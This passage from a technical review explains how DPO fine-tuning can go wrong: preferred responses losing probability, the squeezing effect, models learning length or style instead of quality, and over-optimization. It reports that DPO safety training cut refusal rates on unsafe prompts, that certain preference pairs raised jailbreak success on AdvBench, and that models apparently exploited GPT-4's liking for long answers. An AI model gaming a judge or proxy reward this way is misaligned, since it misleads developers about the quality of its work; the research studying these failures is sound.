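To test CHES on ordinary data, the team scored all the pairs in UltraFeedback, took subsets of 512 pairs around the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles, and ran DPO on each. In every model, the likelihood of the preferred responses fell more at higher percentiles. On the lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred responses became more likely. Edit distance, which counts how many changes turn one text into the other, did not predict the falls, although earlier work had suggested it as a warning sign.

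In the most serious result, safety training with DPO made two chat models refuse fewer unsafe requests. The models already refused most such requests, and Razin and colleagues were trying to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for refusals. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or as compliance, and refusals were preferred. When both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell similarly on the test prompts.

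The training aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop in refusals. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. These pairs resemble the pair No and Never, in that making one refusal less likely also makes the other less likely, and compliant answers become more likely. Training separately on pairs of two compliant answers did similar damage.

### The squeezing effect

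*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) proposes another mechanism, the *squeezing effect*, which comes from the softmax function. When a gradient step lowers the probability of one response, it also raises the score of every other response in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely response gets the largest increase. After normalization, that response can take probability from nearly all the others.

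The next table shows this for four possible responses, each with its own score, after a step of size 1. A is the model's favorite, B is the preferred response in the training pair, and D is a very unlikely response.

| Response | Start | Push down D | Push down A | Push down D and pull up B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.743 | 0.639 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.198 | 0.326 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.047 | 0.032 |
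| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.003 |

Pushing down D, which had only 1% of the probability, moves nine percentage points to A and nearly halves B's probability. Pushing down A instead raises the probability of all the others. This may explain why on-policy data can help. A rejected response sampled from the model itself is more likely under the model than one from an old dataset, so pushing it down takes less probability from the other responses.

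Ren and Sutherland prove that when training penalizes a response, that response loses probability and the most likely of the other responses gains probability. They say this squeezing generally gets worse when the penalized response is less likely to begin with, though they don't guarantee it.

To look for the effect in language models, Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on 5,000 examples from each of two datasets, using Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked paraphrases of both responses and unrelated text. Almost everything they tracked became less likely. But when they added up the log-probabilities of the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred response, the total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. The model was putting more probability on its most likely tokens, whether or not anyone preferred them.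 Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why some models start repeating phrases after DPO.

The squeezing explanation leaves out the pull that a real DPO step also exerts on the preferred response, as the last column of the table shows. In this simple setting, the pull exactly cancels the side effects of the push, so the scores of A and C do not change and B more than doubles. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred response cannot lose probability when there is one prompt, the answers are single tokens and the hidden state is fixed. In longer responses, the push and the pull act after different preceding words, so they need not cancel, and the hidden states also change. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that squeezing becomes more complicated under these conditions.

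The two accounts also differ on where the probability goes. In the three-token case, squeezing alone would have favored No, which started at 0.90, but Yes rose from 0.05 because of the direction the hidden state moved. Similarity is still a problem with on-policy data, because the models that lost their refusals had trained on their own responses. Squeezing seems most relevant to offline data with rejected responses that the model would hardly ever write. Both can happen in the same run, for example when an old dataset pairs two similar answers that are both unlikely.

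DPO reduces its weight on a pair as the margin grows, which should limit the push on improbable rejected responses. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, finds that this is often not enough. It attributes squeezing to the large, noisy gradients that still come from responses the model already rejects easily. The problem may extend beyond DPO. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) applies the same analysis to the reinforcement learning method GRPO and describes a related effect.

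### Why rejected responses fall faster

Even when the preferred response gains probability, the rejected one usually changes more. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, explain this with the derivatives of the loss. As before, $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the ratios of the trained model's probability to the reference model's for the two responses. Then

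$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \rho_w}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \rho_l}\right| = \frac{\rho_l}{\rho_w}$$

If the preferred response has doubled in probability and the rejected one has fallen to a tenth, the loss is 20 times more sensitive to the rejected response. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model to avoid bad answers more readily than to produce good ones.

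The derivation assumes that the preferred response has already gained probability, so it cannot explain why its probability would fall. It also takes derivatives with respect to probabilities, which a network's parameters do not adjust directly. With respect to log-probabilities, the two derivatives are equal in size. A simpler reason for the asymmetry is that a log-probability cannot rise above 0 but can fall without limit. In the last column of the squeezing table, the preferred response gains 0.78 in log-probability and the rejected one loses 1.22, although the step changed their scores by the same amount.

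Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, derive the same ratio and add an experiment. They trained a small network on four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The preferred responses gained probability at first, but once the rejected ones were close to zero, the preferred ones also declined and the two unseen responses gained. The effect was mildest when both responses in each pair started out fairly likely, with a probability of 0.12 each, a setting meant to imitate on-policy data. In that setting, the average probability of the preferred responses peaked at about 0.6. Yan and colleagues suggest that the late decline happens because the two responses share tokens and patterns, which is again an explanation based on similarity.

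### What the remedies change

As a remedy, Razin and colleagues trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. Most of these pairs contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer. The filtering prevented the loss of refusals, and scoring the pairs took little compute. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Nobody has shown that such severe filtering would suit general chat training, where the discarded pairs may contain useful information.

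Another common remedy keeps all the pairs and adds a term to the loss that rewards a high probability for the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The added term pushes the preferred response's log-probability up at a rate of $\lambda\|g_w\|^2$. It needs no extra forward pass, because DPO already computes this log-probability, but developers have to choose λ. In the three-token case at β = 0.1, λ would have to exceed about 0.28 to stop the probability of No from falling at the start. A smaller value would only slow the fall. In the refusal experiment, the added term also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates further. The variant DPO-Positive applies its added term only while the preferred response is below its starting probability.

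Developers can also weaken the push against the rejected response. In the three-token case, the probability of "No" stops falling only when that push is cut to about 15% of full strength. Mouiche and Bahi's gate weakens the push only for rejected responses that are already improbable, which is when squeezing is worst. The gate also keeps the gradient from fading. But if the push is too weak, the model may learn little about which answers to avoid.

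Ren and Sutherland change the starting model instead. Before DPO, they fine-tune it on both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones are no longer so unlikely. At first this makes the model slightly worse than an ordinarily fine-tuned one, winning 47% of comparisons according to both ChatGPT and Claude. After four epochs of DPO on each model, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. The drawbacks are a larger fine-tuning stage and deliberate training on worse answers.

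### Changing the divergence

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. The KL divergence is one of a family of measures that average a function $f(\rho)$ over the reference model's responses, where ρ is again the ratio of the two models' probabilities. For KL, $f(\rho) = \rho\log\rho$. Other functions lead to a loss like DPO's, with $\beta f'(\rho)$ in place of $\beta\log\rho$.

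They show that the same loss also follows from a weaker objective, which penalizes movement only on the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those in it, the best policy under the weaker objective lowers the probability of every response in the dataset to at most $c$ times its original value, where $c$ is the point at which $f$ is smallest. For KL, $c$ is 0.37, but the probability can fall much further. At β = 0.1, a response whose reward is 0.5 below that of the best response outside the dataset can drop to 0.25% of its original probability.

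A function whose minimum is at 1 or higher avoids this forced decline. Pipano and colleagues chose $f(\rho) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log\rho)^2$, which has its minimum at 1, and called the method SquaredPO. It works like DPO with a separate beta, β/ρ, for each response. If the preferred response loses half its probability, its beta doubles. The push on the rejected response also stops much sooner. At β = 0.01, when the rejected response has fallen to a thousandth of its original probability, it contributes 69 to the margin under SquaredPO and 0.07 under DPO.

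They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the original model's. The comparison includes χPO, an earlier variant with $c$ = 0.57.

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided the deterioration, but it barely improved on the original model. All three methods used settings typical for DPO, so tuning might help the other two. Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, though less. Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred responses whose probability fell in the first epoch kept losing probability in every later one, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. In a second setting, with a smaller Qwen2 model and UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6% for DPO and 1.6% for SquaredPO.

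The method adds no new setting to tune and needs no extra data. However, the proof shows only that $f$ must have its minimum at 1 or higher to prevent the decline, and this condition may not be sufficient. The proof also covers only optimal policies, while Razin and colleagues' theory concerns individual training steps, so changing $f$ does not remove the risk from similar pairs.

### When a fall is harmless

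A model will almost never write the exact responses in its training pairs, so a drop in their probability matters only if similar good responses also become less likely. For open-ended requests with many acceptable answers, the probability can easily shift to another good answer. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record.

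Pipano and colleagues' results after one epoch support this. The likelihood of preferred responses had fallen further under DPO than under SquaredPO, but the two models scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2 (29.6% and 29.2% with length control). Both also scored about 7.92 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

In mathematics, a shift of probability away from the preferred answer is less likely to be harmless, because most alternatives to a correct solution are wrong. Refusals carry a similar risk, because if probability moves away from refusals as a group, the model becomes more likely to comply.

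### Detecting displacement

Developers cannot detect displacement from the reward margin or reward accuracy, but they can by logging the change in log-probability separately for preferred and rejected responses. This takes almost no extra work, since DPO already computes the values. The distribution of these changes is worth plotting as well as the average. Pipano and colleagues plotted it for 92,900 preferred summaries and found extreme falls in log-probability under DPO but none under SquaredPO.

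Ren and Sutherland tracked the log-probability of the model's most likely next tokens, which comes from the same forward pass. If it rises quickly while the log-probabilities of both responses fall, squeezing is a likely cause.

CHES can identify risky pairs before training starts. However, its ranking is based on the starting model's hidden states and may become outdated as they change. It also does not predict which responses will gain probability, so it cannot show whether the displacement will be benign.

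To find out how training changed a model's responses, developers have to sample responses to the same prompts before and after training and check the property they care about. For safety training, that means measuring the refusal rate on unsafe prompts, including some not in the training data. Reading some of the samples can also reveal repeated phrases, which the refusal rate doesn't measure.

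## Learning the style of preferred answers instead of their quality

Even if a model trained with DPO ranks every pair correctly and makes the preferred answers more likely, it may have learned little about what makes an answer good. In *style imitation*, the model learns surface features of the preferred answers, such as length, format or tone, but not the quality that judges preferred them for. Researchers can test for this by holding those features fixed and checking whether the gain in preference scores remains. If a model wins 60% of comparisons with its pre-DPO version, but only 50% when both answers have the same length, format and tone, its whole gain came from style.

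Learning a style can still be worthwhile, because some raters want short answers or numbered steps. The test alone cannot identify these cases, because a style shared by both answers gives neither an advantage, even if raters want that style. Developers also need to know what the raters were judging. Style imitation is a failure when raters chose answers for being correct or safe and the model learned only that such answers tend to be long or confident.

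### Why the loss cannot tell which feature mattered

Suppose that in 80 of 100 pairs, the preferred answer is correct and long, and the rejected one is wrong and short. In the other 20, both answers are correct and the preferred one is longer. The table compares three hypothetical models that assign implicit reward to different features.

| Implicit reward | Loss on the 100 pairs | Loss after adding 10 pairs | Margin of a short correct answer over a long wrong one |
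|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for being correct | 0.153 | 0.141 | 4 |
| 4 for being long | 0.018 | 0.382 | −4 |
| 2 for each | 0.040 | 0.099 | 0 |

Preference data can distinguish two features only through pairs in which the features don't coincide. In the 80 pairs where the correct answer is also the longer one, all three models have a reward margin of 4 and the same loss. On the other 20 pairs, the model that rewards length has the lowest loss, even if the raters cared only about correctness and picked the longer answers by chance. That model would prefer a long wrong answer to a short correct one. In the 10 added pairs, raters preferred a short correct answer to a long wrong one, and these pairs are enough to give the length model the highest loss.

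DPO can also turn a small difference in style into a large one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows that if the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws from the distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimizes the loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose long answers are no better than short ones but make up 60% of the preferred answers and 50% of the rejected ones. At β = 0.1, DPO multiplies the odds of a long answer by $(1.2/0.8)^{10}$, or about 58. A model that initially gave long answers half the time would end up giving them 98% of the time.

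The paper's finding that the preferred answers matter most is based partly on experiments in which a reward model ranked five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt by quality. When the worst answer was always the rejected one, improving the preferred answer from low to best quality raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best answer was always the preferred one, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% as the rejected answer changed. The paper also proves that if the current model writes the rejected answers and beta is small, DPO is close to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy everything about its examples, so DPO under these conditions would also teach the model features that did not affect the judge's choice.

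### Why surface features may come first

DPO learns some differences faster than others. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, Im and Li (2024) trained Llama-2-7B to answer Yes to statements that fit a persona, such as "agreeableness", and No to statements that contradict it. They define a persona's *preference distinguishability* as the distance between the model's average final hidden states for the two kinds of statement. They prove that when training changes only the output layer, how far the weights can move in a given number of steps is at most proportional to this distance. In their experiments, the loss fell fastest for the most distinguishable personas, whether they trained only the output layer or the whole model. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern.

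When a model learns several behaviors at once, the first DPO update can improve some much more than others. Let $b_i$ be the difference between the two average hidden states for behavior $i$, and $\bar b$ the average of these differences over all behaviors. The first update improves behavior $i$ in proportion to $\bar b\cdot b_i$. If there are two behaviors whose differences are at right angles, and one difference is five times as long as the other, the behavior with the longer difference improves 25 times as much.

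Extending this to style is an inference, because Im and Li measured differences between statements in the prompt, and the answers were always Yes or No. But length and format probably differ more consistently from pair to pair than correctness does, since wrong answers contain different errors. If so, DPO would learn length and format early, and the weight on each pair would shrink before the model learned anything subtler. In the table above, rewarding length alone reduces the weight to 0.018.

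### Length

Longer answers have an additional advantage because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02, the total log-probability rises by 6 for a 300-token answer and by 2 for a 100-token answer. At β = 0.1, this adds 0.4 to the longer answer's reward margin over the shorter one, regardless of content.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They apply Feng and colleagues' ratio of derivatives, which implies that the loss is more sensitive to the less probable response in a pair, usually the longer one. When the longer answer is preferred, DPO therefore strongly raises its probability. When the longer answer is rejected, DPO mainly trains the model to avoid it, which does not necessarily make short answers more likely.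 The sum over tokens is a firmer explanation, because the ratio concerns probabilities rather than log-probabilities.

Their remedy, LD-DPO, leaves token log-probabilities unchanged up to the length of the shorter response and multiplies those of the remaining tokens by a factor between 0 and 1. In tests on three model families, it produced answers 10% to 40% shorter than DPO's and improved benchmark scores.

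DPO can make a model's answers much longer even when the preferred answers in its training data are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B on the HH-RLHF dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for rejected answers in the dialogues, and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average. Smaller beta produced longer answers, and length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the implicit rewards of the generated answers.

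Most of the lengthening happened early. In the dialogue run at β = 0.1, answers nearly doubled in length within the first 10% of an epoch. The win rate against the dataset's preferred answers, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. Further training made the answers longer and moved the model further from the reference. Park and colleagues suspect that the model was exploiting GPT-4's known preference for long answers, and that this explains why DPO often seems to converge within a few hundred steps.

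They also trained models with an extra term, $\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)$, in the reward margin, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. With α = 0.01, a pair starts with a weight of 0.38 instead of 0.5 if its preferred answer is 50 tokens longer, and 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter. With this term, the win rate in the dialogue task rose steadily for two epochs and finished above that of ordinary DPO. The answers were almost half as long as ordinary DPO's, and the KL divergence was less than 40% as large.

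At similar average lengths, the models with the extra term had win rates up to about 20% higher on dialogues and 15% higher on summaries. This suggests that the preference data contain information about quality that ordinary DPO had not fully used. But these models also had a lower beta, which let them move further from the reference. When beta was the same, the differences in win rate were not statistically significant.

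### Pairs that give the answer away

Developers often build preference pairs by labeling a stronger model's answer as preferred and an answer from the model being trained as rejected. The two models write differently, so style alone can reveal which answer is preferred. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested how this affects safety in six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They built several sets of pairs from the same 10,000 prompts and ran DPO on each set. They tried to elicit harmful answers from the resulting models with 100 prompts from the AdvBench benchmark. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded for four of the models.

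| Model | GPT-4o's answer preferred to the model's own | Best and worst answers from 11 models | Best and worst of the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 25% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 30% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52% | 5% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 39% | 29% |

With the GPT-4o pairs, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. A linear classifier could also separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones almost perfectly. Pairs of the model's own answers were harder to separate, and the loss fell slowly with them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the GPT-4o pairs let the models learn superficial patterns instead of safe behavior. Pairs that were very hard to separate did not give the best results either, perhaps because they contained too little information about safety.

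It is unclear what the superficial patterns were. In a related dataset, which paired human-chosen answers with the model's own, 51% of attacks succeeded. The success rate was 49% after matching the average lengths of the two kinds of answer, 60% after removing formatting artifacts, and 53% after matching the answers' relevance. With only 100 test prompts, the smaller changes could easily be noise.

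Differences in labeling may also explain part of the gap in the table. A reward model chose the safest of the model's own answers, while the answers in the first column counted as preferred only because they came from GPT-4o. However, choosing from 11 models' answers in the same way still produced less safe models than choosing from the model's own answers.

A shortcut can also come from a model's reasoning trace, which users may never read. In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue*, Zhu (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to write a reasoning trace and then rewrite a neutral Chinese sentence in the voice of a fictional character, so style was the goal of training. The main style score gave credit for style only if the rewrite kept the original meaning. With ordinary DPO, the model separated all the preference pairs correctly by step 60, but its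 score stayed at 0.610, the same as after supervised fine-tuning.

Zhu suspected that the model was telling the responses apart by their reasoning traces. In a second version, both responses in a pair had the same trace, so the trace's contribution to the margin canceled and only the rewrites could differ. The score rose to 0.632. This is fairly weak evidence for a shortcut, because the test set had only 150 items. Without the requirement to preserve meaning, both versions also improved style equally, from 0.656 to about 0.73, so the shared traces may have helped mainly by preserving meaning.

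### What changes inside the model

Researchers have also looked for signs of superficial learning in the model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text, often by studying toxicity. Lee and colleagues (2024) suggested that DPO makes a model less toxic by damping a few "toxic neurons". In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models.

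They trained a *probe*, a linear classifier that detects toxic text from a model's final-layer activations, and found the 256 neurons whose output was most closely aligned with the probe's toxic direction. They then set these neurons in the original model to the average activations they had after DPO. This technique, *activation patching*, reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

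The remaining reduction in toxicity came from small shifts across the whole network. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the output away from the toxic direction, and the others moved it closer. Patching every neuron that moved the output away reproduced about 85% and 94% of DPO's effect in two models and exceeded it in the other two. Patching could exceed DPO's effect because it left out all the neurons that worked against the reduction.

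In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that DPO teaches a model "how to behave, not what to believe". They start from the three-token case, where the gap between No and Never widens fastest when the hidden state moves along the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. This result is exact for any two tokens that could follow the same text. But the direction differs between token pairs, so it does not follow that DPO shifts every hidden state in the same way. *MetaSteer* (2026) notes that this wider claim relies on a local approximation.

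The main evidence for the claim is therefore experimental. Raina and colleagues measured how DPO changed Llama-2-7B's final hidden state on a set of prompts, then averaged the changes. Most of the individual changes pointed in nearly the same direction as the average, with cosine similarities in the high 0.9s. Subtracting the average change from the trained model's hidden states almost restored the original behavior.

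These findings can fit with those on toxicity, since many small changes in different neurons can add up to a shift in one direction. But when Yang and colleagues subtracted only their probe's toxic direction, toxicity fell less than it did under DPO in all four models. One direction may therefore miss part of what DPO does, although the smaller drop could also be because they limited the size of the shift to preserve text quality.

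Other evidence suggests that DPO's effects are easy to reverse. Im and Li found that models learned reversed preferences faster after DPO than before it, and that on HH-RLHF a few early steps of this retraining could undo most of the original training. But a change that is easy to reverse is not necessarily a change in style, because a shift towards more careful and accurate answers could also follow a single direction in the activations. These experiments compare models before and after DPO, so they cannot show whether RLHF would change the activations differently.

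### Is the objective at fault, or the data?

Liu and colleagues attribute long answers mainly to DPO's objective. Others have blamed preference data that favor long answers, a bias that any method would learn. The success of LD-DPO and the length penalty does not settle the dispute, because either could shorten answers even if the bias came from the data.

There is good evidence that the data matter. Wang and colleagues kept the loss the same but replaced pairs of the model's own answers with GPT-4o pairs, which raised the success rate of attacks by 29 to 49 percentage points across the six models. RLHF can amplify small biases too. If raters choose the longer of two answers 60% of the time and their preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF with an accurate reward model has the same optimal policy as DPO, so it also multiplies the odds of a long answer by 58. Park and colleagues point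 out that models trained with RLHF lengthen their answers by far more than the length difference in the data.

Most likely, the bias comes from the data and both methods amplify it. DPO's sum over tokens may add to the length bias, but none of these experiments measures that effect separately. Researchers could test this directly by training models with DPO and RLHF on the same pairs, once as collected and once with the lengths balanced. If DPO lengthened answers on the balanced pairs and RLHF did not, that would be strong evidence that DPO's objective contributes to the bias. Im and Li expect preference distinguishability to affect reinforcement learning much as it affects DPO, but they did not test this.

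### Detecting style imitation

If a linear classifier fitted before training separates preferred from rejected answers almost perfectly, the model may be able to do the same without learning what the judges valued. A training loss that falls to nearly zero within a few steps is a similar warning.

After training, developers can compare a model's ordinary win rate with a length-controlled one. The 805-question AlpacaEval 2 estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Length control matters because automated judges can be strongly biased. Park and colleagues cite a study in which the win rates GPT-4 gave a group of models correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in their answers. Length control does not correct for format or tone, so a model can still gain from headings or a confident manner.

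Developers can test these features more directly by editing an answer in two ways. One version changes the style but keeps every fact, and the other keeps the style but introduces an error. If a change of tone alters the implicit reward more than a serious error does, the model has probably learned the wrong feature. The same writer should produce both versions, because differences between writers' styles may also affect the reward.

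In a student project, *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira (2025) used a design close to this one. They had a model write preferred answers in an authoritative, sycophantic or persuasive tone while trying to preserve the content, then used these answers to train Qwen2.5-0.5B. The model trained on authoritative answers had the highest accuracy on held-out preference pairs, 86% compared with 67% for ordinary UltraFeedback training, but the lowest accuracy of the DPO models on a set of standard benchmarks, 0.30 compared with 0.56. The experiment can't isolate the effect of tone, because the preferred and rejected answers came from different models, and the stylized runs used a much lower beta and fewer steps.

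Tests of correctness should accompany tests of preference and measure the property at stake. Wang and colleagues' ways of building pairs produced models with almost the same scores on general benchmarks when applied to general prompts, but very different levels of safety when the prompts concerned safety. A developer who chose between the methods by general scores would have missed the risk. Judging style alone can also mislead. In Zhu's comparison, a larger model prompted to imitate the characters scored 4.9 out of 5 for persona, the highest of any system, but it had filled its rewrites with the characters' favorite terms and often changed the meaning of the original sentences.

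Developers could also train separate probes for length, tone and correctness, and measure how far DPO moves the activations along each probe's direction. A probe shows only that the activations contain information about a feature, and the model may not use that information to generate answers. Developers can test whether it does by shifting the activations along the probe's direction and seeing whether the answers change, as Yang and colleagues did for toxicity.

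## Over-optimization and what training curves hide

A model trained with DPO often improves at first and then *over-optimizes*, meaning that further training still lowers the loss but makes the model's output worse.

Over-optimization also occurs in RLHF, where researchers first measured it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters to label the data for a second reward model, the proxy. They then optimized against the proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, too much optimization lowered the gold score.

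In DPO, the implicit reward takes the place of a separate proxy reward model, and developers can track it only through the loss, the reward margin and reward accuracy. Over-optimization therefore means that these measures keep improving while the quality of sampled answers peaks and then falls.

Optimizing a proxy does not always lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant still ranks every answer correctly, so choosing answers by it does no harm. The harm comes from errors that favor the answers that optimization makes more common.

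### Many policies fit the same pairs

Preference pairs cover a tiny fraction of the responses a model could write. Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, and judges compared only two of them, A and B, and preferred A. The table shows a reference model and three hypothetical policies, with β = 0.1 and a true quality score out of 10 for each response.

| | Quality | Reference | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
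|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 8 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Probability of B | 5 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability of C | 7 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Probability of D | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| DPO loss | | 0.693 | 0.589 | 0.589 | 0.589 |
| KL from the reference | | 0 | 0.29 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Expected quality | | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 2.3 |

All three policies make A nine times as likely as B, so they have the same reward margin, reward accuracy and loss. Policies 2 and 3 also match in KL divergence and in the probability they give to each of A and B. They differ only in which response outside the comparison data gained probability, yet Policy 2 is better than the reference model and Policy 3 is far worse.

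*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes DPO training as a logistic regression with one coefficient per possible response. Each coefficient is the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for that response to the reference model's. Each preference pair is a row of data with +1 for the preferred response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. There are far more coefficients than rows, so the coefficients can change in many ways without affecting the loss.

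In their simplest example, one judge prefers the first response to the second, another judge prefers the second to the first, and nobody compares the third. If the reference model gives the first two equal probability, a policy that splits its probability evenly between them minimizes the loss. So does a policy that puts almost all of its probability on the third. (When labels never conflict, the loss has no finite minimum, but the same ambiguity exists at every value of the loss.)

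They also trained a small network to choose paths through a tree with three options at each step, using a single preference between two paths. DPO moved substantial probability to paths outside the training data, and repeated runs distributed it differently.

### A peak within one epoch

In their main experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of beta, and GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset. For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model increased.

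The runs with the loosest KL constraint peaked after only 25% of an epoch and then declined as the KL divergence kept growing. Each pair appears only once in an epoch, so repeated training on the same pairs cannot explain the decline. The KL divergence at the peak varied between runs, so developers could not reuse it. At the same settings, the 1B model moved much further from its reference than the larger models and over-optimized almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

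To describe these curves, they borrowed a formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to RLHF:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $R$ is quality, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and falls back to its starting level once the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in quality more than they support this particular equation.

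Adding Park and colleagues' length penalty changed the curve for the 2.8B model but did not prevent the decline, so length was not the only cause.

### More epochs, more rounds and wrong labels

The same pattern appeared in later experiments with newer models. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) ran DPO for several epochs on UltraFeedback, starting from Llama, Zephyr and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply.

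Fresh data do not always prevent a decline. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds. After each round, the model wrote new responses, a reward model labeled them, and the latest policy became the reference model. They also flipped a fraction of the labels at random. The table gives the win rate against the supervised model.

| Round | No flipped labels | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
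|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.2% | 56.8% | 53.0% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 61.5% | 55.4% |
| 3 | 63.9% | 59.7% | 53.2% |

Without flipped labels, the model was still improving in the third round. Fu and Xue conclude that errors accumulate when each reference model inherits the mistakes of the one before. With about 1,000 test prompts, the 1.8-point fall at 10% noise could be sampling error. But on prompts from a different dataset, the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, which is harder to attribute to chance. Using a weighted average of all the earlier models as the reference raised the third-round result at 10% noise to 68.4%.

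### What holds the policy back in online training

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning can work without a reference model. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses. SimPO, the DPO variant without a reference model, follows from this objective as DPO follows from the RLHF objective, except for SimPO's length normalization and target margin.

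At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, Pythia models of all three sizes over-optimized quickly with the entropy bonus, while training with a KL penalty remained stable. At $10^{-7}$, the 1B model improved, but it did just as well without the bonus. The 2.8B model over-optimized even at half that rate and never outperformed the supervised model it started from.

The KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from the reference model, which pulls the policy back. The entropy bonus, however, grows as the policy's responses become less probable, so it can reward the drift. Each setting had only one run, so the differences between model sizes are uncertain. SimPO itself works well offline, perhaps because its fixed target margin and the dataset limit how far the policy moves.

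### How well the implicit reward judges unfamiliar responses

As the policy changes, its responses look less like the training data. In RLHF, the explicit reward model can score such responses wrongly, and the policy then trains on those scores. In DPO, the policy and the implicit reward are the same model, so an error in one is also an error in the other. At β = 0.1, an implicit reward that is 0.5 too high makes a response about 150 times too likely relative to one whose reward is correct.

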